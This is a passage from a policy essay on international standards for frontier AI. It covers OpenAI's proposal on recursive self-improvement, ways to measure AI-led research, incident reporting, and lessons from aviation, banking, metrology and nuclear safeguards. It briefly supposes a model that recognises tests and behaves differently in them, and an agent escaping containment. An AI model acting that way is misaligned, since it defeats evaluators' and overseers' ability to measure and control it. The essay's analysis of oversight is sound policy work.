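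The count of incidents is uncertain too. Between July and October, four laboratories disclosed about 30 cases, while the Mitiga executive counted more than 80. His company sells security products, and he may have used a broader definition. But even a laboratory with a fixed definition can only count the incidents it detects. If the laboratory in the example caught 80% of incidents in the first year and 40% in the second, the true numbers would be 25 and 100. The rate would be 25 per million hours in both years, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from weaker monitoring. A laboratory should therefore publish both its incident rate and the share of staged incidents it catches.

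## Writing international technical standards

If one laboratory counts near misses as incidents and another doesn't, their incident rates aren't usefully comparable. The same goes for test scores and figures on how much research AI leads. International technical standards would give every laboratory the same definitions and methods. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI called on the United States to lead other countries in writing such standards for frontier AI, including for recursive self-improvement (RSI).

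### From a global body to technical standards

OpenAI's earlier ideas were more ambitious. In May, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global AI body that could include China. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested forming it by linking CAISI, the American testing body, with other countries' AI safety institutes. The body might develop safety benchmarks, share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept China's participation. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought talks with China were worthwhile but expected them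 to achieve only a little.

Sam Altman went further in a Financial Times article on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. The forum could therefore withhold the technology from those that didn't. Altman also wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs".

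By September, OpenAI was asking for less. Constantin quotes the company as saying the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. This is much easier to agree on, since no country gives up authority. But a laboratory that ignored the standards would lose nothing unless its own government or its customers insisted on them.

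### What OpenAI proposed in September

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. OpenAI is therefore asking for rules on something it intends to do. It opposes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely, and says the decision to proceed should also depend on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

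InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's three reasons for acting internationally. Countries are writing different rules for evaluating models and reporting incidents, so they will struggle to compare risks or respond together to a threat that crosses borders. A country that acts alone faces the same collective action problem as a developer that pauses alone. Few countries have much expertise in frontier models. Common methods would help most with the differing rules and the shortage of expertise. They would do less about collective action, because a developer that fears losing ground to a rival needs to know that the rival is being careful too.

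OpenAI wants standards in three areas. The first is measuring progress relevant to RSI, including how much autonomous research takes place inside a company. The second is human oversight, especially which automated processes should trigger immediate review by a person. The third is incidents, with common severity levels and rules for tracking and reporting. An OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover pre-deployment tests as well as real-world use (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

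Oversight will probably be the hardest to standardise. Two laboratories can count agent-hours the same way even if they organise their research very differently, but a rule about when a person must step in depends on what the agents can do and who is available to understand their work. A common rule for high-stakes actions, such as launching a large training run, would be a realistic start.

None of the three areas includes the shared rules for slowing or stopping development that OpenAI had called for on 9 September. A common measure of progress would make such rules possible, but governments would still have to decide what level of progress would trigger them.

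CAISI and national industry bodies would lead the writing, and AI safety institutes in other countries would contribute. They would consult academics, independent experts, and developers of both open and closed models. OpenAI says the standards shouldn't favour particular companies, countries or business models. It also wants secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other about new vulnerabilities, NDTV Profit reports.

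NIST, CAISI's parent agency, already has a way to start developing standards. One group in its AI consortium writes "zero drafts", preliminary standards that are as complete as the group can make them. NIST then submits these to the private organisations that develop formal standards, so that they have a text to work from.

Someone also has to turn a finished standard into questions that an assessor can answer. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to do this. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will write open specifications that translate international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check whether a company conforms. For example, if a standard required "timely human review" of a training run, Appia might specify which log entries would show that the review took place and how soon.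 These choices can make a standard strict or easy to meet, so who writes them matters almost as much as who writes the standard.

### The institutes that would do the work

Ten AI safety institutes and similar bodies already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members represent Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. OpenAI's list of countries with institutes also has ten names, but it includes Germany and India and leaves out the EU and the United States. Leaving out the United States makes sense because CAISI would lead the work. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explained before the launch that Germany takes part in the Network only through the EU. India isn't a member, and China is on neither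 list.

OpenAI credits CAISI with creating the Network in 2024, but Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. At the same time, members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name and shifted their focus to the science of measurement. For the United States to lead the standards work, the Network would therefore need a new coordinator or an agreed division of labour.

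The Network's members have jointly tested several models. For its launch in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to get comparable results. None of these tests measured automated AI research.

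In July 2026, the Network completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes its four parts. Evaluators should define what they want to learn and choose suitable benchmarks, then use comparable settings and scoring criteria. They should also refine their methods until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires, and keep logs that let them find faults in the setup. Two institutes that followed this guidance would be more likely to get the same score for the same model on a research benchmark. But AISI's summary does not cover how to count the research that agents do inside a laboratory, when a person must intervene, or how to grade an incident.

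The members plan to work on agents next, which should bring them closer to automated research, but they first have to settle the more basic question of how to test whole AI systems, not just models. In February, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this among the problems on which members had no agreed practice. Singapore's institute has since published suggestions, including realistic test environments and measures of how a system reached its result. An automated research process is harder to test than a single system because it combines thousands of agents with the people who direct them. Testing the agents alone would miss much of what determines the outcome.

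### Aviation

OpenAI cites aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. In 1944, governments agreed to establish the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Finlay (2026) notes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that ICAO replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework.

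The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards on subjects such as pilot licensing and airworthiness by a two-thirds vote, and governments write them into national law. A government that can't or won't apply a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, and ICAO informs the other members. Countries must recognise each other's licences and airworthiness certificates if the rules under which they were issued meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO also audits governments to see whether they supervise aviation properly.

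ICAO can't ground an airline, but individual countries can restrict access to their airports. When America's Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the agency restored the rating in 2023. An airline that wants foreign passengers therefore has a strong interest in how well its own government supervises it.

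Notified differences would suit AI standards well. A country could adopt the common method for measuring AI-led research but declare that its laboratories leave classified projects out of their figures. Everyone else would then know the figures were incomplete, which is much better than having no figures or misleading ones.

Auditing governments instead of companies is also attractive, because an international body could check whether CAISI had enough staff, access and legal authority without seeing any laboratory's secrets. But frontier developers are concentrated in very few countries, so most of the important audits would be of the American and Chinese governments, and neither is likely to welcome them.

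Restricting market access gives governments less leverage over AI research than over airlines. An airline needs a foreign government's permission to land in its country, but a laboratory can use a model to build its successor without asking any foreign government. Governments could still refuse to let a company sell the finished model unless auditors had checked how the company developed it. This would put pressure on developers that depend on foreign customers, but not on a secret government project.

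### Banks' own risk models

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its rules have no legal force, so members have to put them into national law. Reviewers from other members then grade the result and publish the grade. In 2014, they rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept several of the exceptions they had criticised. Publishing grades can shame a country into fixing an oversight, but it has less effect on a deliberate political choice.

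The Committee's trouble with banks' own risk models offers a more useful lesson for AI. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its assets, weighted by risk. With a minimum of 8%, a $100 loan requires $8 of capital if its risk weight is 100%, but only $4 if the weight is 50%. Rules agreed in 2004 let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, which gave them a financial reason to rate those loans as safe.

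In 2013, the Committee published a study in which 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical portfolios. Their assessments differed enough to move a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. In 2017, the Committee agreed on a floor that stops a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If all its loans had a standard weight of 100%, the bank would need at least $5.80 of capital for every $100 lent.

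Laboratories now estimate how much of their own work is automated, and Anthropic uses its own models to grade the work. Regulators could copy both of the Committee's remedies by giving every laboratory the same set of work records to grade and by limiting how far a laboratory's own estimate could fall below one made by a standard method. Under the Committee's 72.5% floor, a laboratory whose AI-led share of work was 40% by the standard method could not report less than 29% by its own.

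Banks, however, nearly always prefer a lower risk figure, while a laboratory may want a high automation figure for investors and a low one for regulators. A floor would catch only figures that are too low. It would be simpler to make the laboratory publish both results and explain any large difference.

### The pace of consensus

SC 42, a committee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up jointly in 2017, has the clearest claim to write a formal AI standard. OpenAI takes part in its work. Experts from national delegations turn a proposal into a working draft and then a committee draft, before the national bodies vote. A draft standard passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO's idea of consensus requires the absence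 of sustained opposition on important points, but not unanimity.

Countries get one vote each, so the United States can't simply impose the method its companies prefer. But a standard can easily take three years to develop. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double nine times in that period, becoming 512 times as long. Experts who started with tests for twelve-hour tasks would publish them when models could do tasks that take a person about three years. Regional bodies can be slow too. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, missed the European Commission's April 2025 deadline for standards to support the AI Act. The Network completed its first guidance about 20 months after its launch.

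A list of benchmarks in an AI standard might be obsolete within a year, while a definition of an agent-hour or a rule about keeping logs could last a decade. The formal standard could therefore contain the parts that change slowly and refer to a separate list of tests that the Network updates every few months. NIST's zero drafts could also serve as provisional standards during the formal process, and laboratories could start collecting data in a common format before the final vote.

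Another risk is that delegates reach agreement by avoiding the hard questions, as SC 42's best-known standard suggests. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and a company can be certified as meeting it. These requirements are sensible, but the standard doesn't limit what agents may do or set a level of automation at which a company must act.

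### Comparing measurements

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the most useful lesson for OpenAI's first area. Governments founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) under the Metre Convention of 1875. National measurement institutes now also check each other's work by measuring the same object, or very similar ones, and publishing how far each result lies from an agreed reference value. Since 1999, an arrangement between the institutes has let countries accept each other's calibration certificates based on these comparisons.

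One common test of agreement divides the difference between an institute's result, x, and the reference value, r, by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x − r| / √(U² + V²)

U and V are the 95% margins of error of the institute's result and the reference value. If E is 1 or less, the result agrees with the reference within the stated uncertainty. If E is larger, the institute has made a mistake or claimed more precision than it has.

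AI safety institutes could check their measurements with a frozen open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, much as laboratories check their scales with a kilogram weight. Each institute would run the model through the same research tasks at regular intervals. Because the model would stay the same, any unexplained change in its score would come from the institute's equipment or methods. The approach would work less well for a new model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

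Even a simple quantity needs a careful definition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. Models read text in chunks called tokens. If p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, N is the number of tokens, and L is the sum of −ln p over all of them, then

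perplexity = e^(L/N)

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log-likelihood L of 2,000 nats, but one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. Their perplexities are e² and e^2.5, or about 7.4 and 12.2. The second model appears much worse only because it uses longer tokens. A standard could solve this by requiring L to be divided by the number of characters instead, and it would have to specify a test passage that neither model had seen in training. This measure would still miss some progress, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving how well it predicts ordinary text.

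### A standard for AI-led research

Anthropic's figure of 26% for research led by Claude is the obvious candidate for a common measure, but OpenAI couldn't simply calculate its own figure and compare the two. In the example below, two laboratories do the same work in a month, and the hours are the time a skilled person would have needed to do it.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agents finished it from a high-level request, with no correction | 200 |
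| Agents did most of it, but a researcher corrected their course | 150 |
| Agents did large parts under close direction | 450 |
| People did it without agents | 100 |
| Agents finished it alone, but researchers discarded the result | 100 |

If the first laboratory counts only uncorrected work as led by AI and treats discarded work as a failure, its share is 200 out of 1,000 hours, or 20%. If the second also counts corrected and discarded work, its share is 45%. A third rule, which counts corrected work but excludes discarded work from the total, would give 350 out of 900 hours, or 39%. Each rule is defensible, but a reader who saw only the 20% and 45% figures would think the second laboratory had automated more than twice as much as the first.

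The boundary of "research" matters just as much. If the laboratory that reported 39% added 500 hours of work on customer products, of which AI led 400, its share would rise to 54% with no change in how it develops models. A written standard would have to settle at least these points:

| Item | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | Count work on developing, training, evaluating and securing models, including safety research, but not customer products |
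| Unit | Count a request from a person and everything agents do to fulfil it as one task |
| Weight | Use the hours that an employee who knows the code would need, as estimated by people |
| "Led by AI" | An agent completes most of the task from a high-level request, with no more than two corrections |
| Discarded work | Leave it out of the main figure and publish its amount separately |
| Records | Sample from complete logs of agents and computing jobs, not from messages between staff |
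| Grading | Use graders, human or AI, that have passed a test on a common set of records |
| Reporting | Give the month, the models in use and a 95% margin of error |

The rule on units stops a laboratory from raising its share of AI-led work by having agents split a job into hundreds of small ones. The weighting rule uses the time an employee who knows the code would need, because newcomers, whom METR uses for its time horizons, can take several times longer. If one laboratory used newcomers' times for its AI-led tasks and another used its own experts' times, the first would seem more automated.

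Some work has no sensible human equivalent. Agents might run 10,000 small experiments that no person would have bothered with, and if each is weighted by the time a person would need, the batch could outweigh all the other work in the total. A standard could cap the batch's weight at the time people would have spent on the experiments they would have chosen. Because that cap is a guess, the laboratory should also publish the figure without the batch.

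The graders then need checking. Suppose a panel of experts grades a common set of tasks and finds that AI led 30% of the work, with a margin of four percentage points. The first laboratory's grader estimates 27% and the second's estimates 36%, each with a margin of three points. The combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points in both cases. E is therefore 0.6 for the first grader, which passes, and 1.2 for the second, which fails. The second laboratory should find out which tasks its grader misjudges and repeat the check. It shouldn't just subtract six points from its published figure, because the error may be larger on other kinds of work.

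Neither laboratory will give its research records to a competitor, so the common set of tasks would have to come from public projects or from old records that companies no longer consider sensitive. The organisers would have to keep the experts' grades secret and replace the tasks regularly to prevent gaming and contamination.

Even then, small differences between laboratories wouldn't mean much. If one reported 26% and another 31%, each with an independent margin of error of four points, the margin on the difference would be about 5.7 points, so the five-point gap could be due to chance. A law that treated the two laboratories differently based on those figures would be hard to defend.

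### Who writes the rules

The companies that would have to follow such a standard have much of the expertise needed to write it. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that providers, rather than regulators, are increasingly setting the standards by which others measure their systems. In the worked example, a company could cut its reported share by nearly half without opposing measurement, if it successfully argued for a rule that excluded corrected work.

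A standard could also favour large companies by requiring records that only they can afford to keep. OpenAI's promise that standards shouldn't favour particular companies is welcome but doesn't prevent this. Governments could pay independent experts to take part, publish each company's comments on the draft, and require the drafters to calculate how every proposed definition would change the results. Publishing those calculations would make self-serving definitions much easier to spot. Excluding the laboratories would be a mistake, because outsiders might then write rules that don't fit how research is done.

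Secrecy also complicates American leadership. In June, an executive order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes how the White House has kept the framework secret. Other governments can hardly adopt methods they aren't allowed to read. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the Network's members couldn't test the newest American models together.

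De Mooy suggests a compromise modelled on export controls. For decades, the American government published the encryption strength or processor speed at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified. An AI standard could similarly publish its definitions and thresholds but keep its test questions secret. This would work particularly well for automated research, where the definitions matter most and few of the questions concern weapons.

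### China

*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), a Gizmodo article republished by ChinaTechNews, asks whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards. Beijing probably wouldn't if CAISI wrote them with allied institutes and presented China with the finished text. Without China's participation, Western developers could also argue that following the standards would put them at a disadvantage.

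China does take part in the older systems, though. It belongs to ICAO, the Basel Committee and the Metre Convention, and participates in SC 42, which held its first plenary in Beijing. The Network could develop methods quickly among its ten members and then take them to SC 42, where Chinese experts could change them before the vote. This would be slower, but it would give China a reason to use the result.

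Incident definitions may be the easiest place to start. Curi reports that before the September summit between the two presidents, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. To do this, they would need some common understanding of which incidents qualify. They could reach one without revealing how much of their research was automated, which both would regard as a strategic secret.

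### Enforcement

Voluntary standards can become binding. A government could write one into law or require it in public contracts, and a large customer could refuse to buy from a developer that didn't follow it. The federal law that OpenAI wants from Congress, for example, would need definitions, which Congress could take from an international standard. World trade rules also make this more likely, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, with exceptions for purposes such as national security.

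In the summer, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, cited by SiliconANGLE, argued that the G7 countries should accept the companies' offer to help set standards only if any agreement was enforceable. In October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they also wanted frontier models kept off external networks at first and considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

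The scientists have a good case for mandatory containment standards, since an escaped agent does the same damage whether or not its developer had signed up to a standard, and engineers already know how to disconnect a computer from a network. A mandatory limit on AI-led research would be premature while laboratories doing identical work could report figures as different as 20% and 45%. Governments could require companies to report by a common method now and decide on limits after a year or two of comparable figures, provided they are willing to act sooner if the figures rise quickly.

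Even when a standard is binding, someone still has to check whether companies follow it. Inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but SiliconANGLE points out that laboratories train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

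## What nuclear safeguards do and how far the comparison holds

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes aren't secretly using nuclear material for weapons. Their system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections is called safeguards. Governments founded the agency in 1957, during the Cold War, so people who want an international body to check AI laboratories often cite it as evidence that rivals can agree to inspections.

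### The idea of an IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any AI project above a threshold of capability or compute. This body could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Companies could start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the idea workable.

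Altman also cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate that month, according to Röhrlich's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*. UN secretary-general António Guterres said in June that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023).

Support for a single institution soon weakened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argued that the problems were too varied, the organisations involved too different, and relations between the major powers too difficult for one body to handle everything. It predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members that would together pool scientific knowledge, promote common standards, share the benefits of AI, and protect collective security. An inspectorate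 would do only part of this. The prediction has mostly been correct. AI safety institutes now develop tests, SC 42 writes formal standards, and the UN has a scientific panel on AI, but no international body inspects laboratories.

The IAEA comparison came up again in 2026, when OpenAI's Chris Lehane used it to describe a possible global body. In July, Accascina argued that the UN should have technical staff inside frontier laboratories (*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, 2026). A candidate to succeed Guterres as UN chief wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 24 November, Guterres asked for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, along with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted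 governments to agree on a framework within a year (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). His requests left open whether a new agency would do the verifying.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, is sceptical of global AI governance. In an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said AI was too complex for anyone to lump together what was happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern it. He preferred some common criteria and direct work with leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

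### How safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each government gives the IAEA a list of its material and the design of every facility that handles it, and sets up a national authority to collect records from the operators. The IAEA then checks the accounts that the country keeps.

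Accounting works much like a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator divides the plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is there. The difference between the records and the measurements is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should contain 600 kg. If the operator finds 597 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error, so the missing 3 kg isn't proof of theft.

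Seals and cameras help inspectors monitor nuclear material between visits. A broken seal is a sign that someone may have opened a container, and cameras record movements in places such as spent fuel ponds. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't have to remeasure everything behind it. When they visit, they compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation, and take samples for analysis in the IAEA's laboratories.

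The IAEA draws a conclusion about each country every year. If a serious discrepancy remains, the director general takes it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA can suspend its own assistance to the country but can't force it to do anything.

### Significant quantities and timeliness

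To plan inspections, the IAEA needs to know how much missing material would matter. Its unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity*, gives the current values:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
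| Low-enriched uranium (less than 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

These values are higher than the minimum needed for a weapon because they allow for losses during manufacture. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about who might be building the bomb. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often if it adopted that figure. The IAEA says in an undated brochure that its funding has not kept pace with demand, so a dispute over changing the unit would also be about funding.

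The IAEA also has to detect a diversion soon enough for governments to respond. It sets its detection goals by estimating how long a country would need to turn the diverted material into weapon parts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimate assumes that the country already has the secret facilities it needs and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The goals are usually one month for ready-to-use plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months if the material is still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA can allow more time if it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

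### The limit of accounting

A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, could handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1% would make the annual balance uncertain by about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities (one is roughly the amount needed for a bomb), so somebody could remove enough plutonium for a bomb and the accounts would still look normal.

If 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors can reliably detect only much larger diversions from the accounts. Suppose they want to catch a diversion 95% of the time and accept false alarms 5% of the time. The missing amount then has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 263 kg, which is nearly 33 significant quantities. To detect one significant quantity (8 kg) with the same reliability, they would have to cut the error from 1% to about 0.03%.

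The operator could measure the plant's stock more often. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect the loss of about 22 kg. But someone who took 0.7 kg a month would have a significant quantity after a year, and no single month would look suspicious. Adding up the monthly balances reduces the annual uncertainty if their errors are independent, but if the errors all come from the same badly calibrated scale, the uncertainty is still 80 kg.

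Large discrepancies have occurred. In 2003, Japan announced that its Tokai reprocessing plant had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium over about 25 years. Japan attributed most of this to plutonium in waste, radioactive decay and errors in earlier estimates.

Inspectors compensate by making a diversion hard to carry out as well as hard to hide in the accounts. They check the pipework during construction, install their own instruments on tanks, take their own samples, watch the exits with cameras, and stay on site while the largest plants operate.

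### Declared and undeclared sites

None of these methods works at a site that inspectors don't know about. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities without finding a diversion. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting, in buildings they previously had no right to enter.

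The inspectors' earlier reports hadn't been wrong about the material Iraq declared. In principle, the safeguards agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, but in practice inspectors spent their time verifying the material Iraq had listed.

In North Korea, inspectors found evidence that the list itself was false. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion. Inspectors could test this because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, while reprocessing removes the americium. With a half-life of about 14.3 years, the ratio of new americium to the remaining plutonium-241 after t years is

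r = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year and 10% after two, so material separated at different times has different ratios. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. US satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

The IAEA demanded a special inspection of these sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April, and in May the Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2019 the IAEA was still monitoring the programme without inspectors in the country (IAEA, 2020).

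Inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq, while in North Korea they found strong evidence of one but were refused access. Better detection could help inspectors find programmes like Iraq's, but North Korea's refusal required a political response.

The IAEA approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997 to help it find undeclared activities. Countries that accept it must also declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, and the production and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal traces of enrichment. They can also compare the declarations with satellite images, trade records and intelligence from governments.

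The protocol doesn't let inspectors search a country at will, and no country has to sign it. According to the IAEA's brochure, 136 countries had a protocol in force, more than two thirds of those with safeguards agreements. The agency took four decades from its founding to get even these powers. If an AI agreement covered only declared data centres, a laboratory could pass every inspection while running its most important research elsewhere.

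### Comparing safeguards with checks on AI research

The comparison is strongest for physical equipment and weakest for deciding what kind of research is forbidden.

| What safeguards rely on | Nuclear weapons | Automated AI research | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Partial |
| Agreed unit | Significant quantity | None yet | Poor |
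| Recognisable forbidden act | Diverting or hiding material | No treaty, and many activities look alike | Poor |
| States as parties | Governments accept inspections | Governments could, but companies run the research | Partial |
| Benefits for members | Access to civilian nuclear technology | Possible access to models or chips | Possible |
| Time to respond | Usually weeks or months | Unknown, perhaps less | Poor |

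Nuclear accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the plant has less left than its records show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a laboratory's inventory would show nothing missing. The diplomat and researcher Vadim Kozyulin considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

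Chips are much closer to nuclear material. They are expensive, physical and hard to make, so inspectors could count them and ask what each cluster was doing. But the same chips become more useful as software improves, and the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by roughly two-thirds each year. If bomb designs improved that quickly, the significant quantity of plutonium would drop from 8 kg to about 100 grams in four years. An AI authority would have to keep revising its limits, whereas the IAEA has used the same values for enriched uranium since 1980.

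There is also no agreed unit for AI research. The significant quantity is based on the amount of nuclear material that could make one bomb, but nobody knows how much automated research would cause a laboratory to lose control of its models. The disagreement over whether a significant quantity of plutonium should be 4 kg or 8 kg shows that a useful unit can be a matter of convention. But both sides can weigh the same lump of plutonium and get nearly the same result, while laboratories still count AI-led work by different rules.

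Defining a violation is harder still for AI research. The NPT allows a country to enrich uranium for power stations, but the country must declare the material and keep it in peaceful use. Inspectors can therefore report hidden material without first proving that the government wanted a bomb. No treaty forbids any kind of automated AI research. If governments banned fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, an inspector would have to know who chose the research question and who approved the next training run, because the same agents could run the same experiments whether people or AI systems made those decisions.

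Negotiators of an AI agreement could follow the nuclear example and rely more on a duty to declare. Governments might require laboratories to register large training runs and any agents that contribute to a successor model. Hiding a run would then be a violation even if nobody could prove how autonomous it was. This requirement would be easier to enforce than a ban based on autonomy, although a registered project could still be dangerous.

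War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that AI also differs from nuclear weapons because developers can release a capability to the public, who can use and improve it for many purposes. This difference matters less for AI that builds its successors, because laboratories use it internally before release.

### Who accepts inspections, and why

The IAEA makes agreements with governments, which then require companies to let inspectors in. AI oversight could work the same way. A national body such as CAISI could collect records from laboratories, and an international team could take its own measurements to check the national body's work. Grossi's example of Rosatom shows that an agency that works with states can also work with companies.

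The bigger problem is that the strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) do not have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions for these countries cover selected facilities under voluntary offers, which also allow them to withdraw material from safeguards.

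An AI agreement copied from the NPT would place strict obligations on countries without frontier laboratories and lighter ones on the United States and China, which have most of those laboratories. An agreement on automated research would instead need to place the heaviest obligations on these two countries, which have the most to lose from accepting them and hold vetoes on the Security Council.

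Countries accepted nuclear safeguards partly because they got something in return. President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953 offered countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up its military use. Altman's proposed forum would similarly share AI with countries that followed its rules. Accascina points to another benefit, assurance. Many countries without nuclear programmes gain from IAEA inspections they could never have organised themselves. In AI, British and American institutes test the most capable models, but the UN's other 191 members have no equivalent arrangement.

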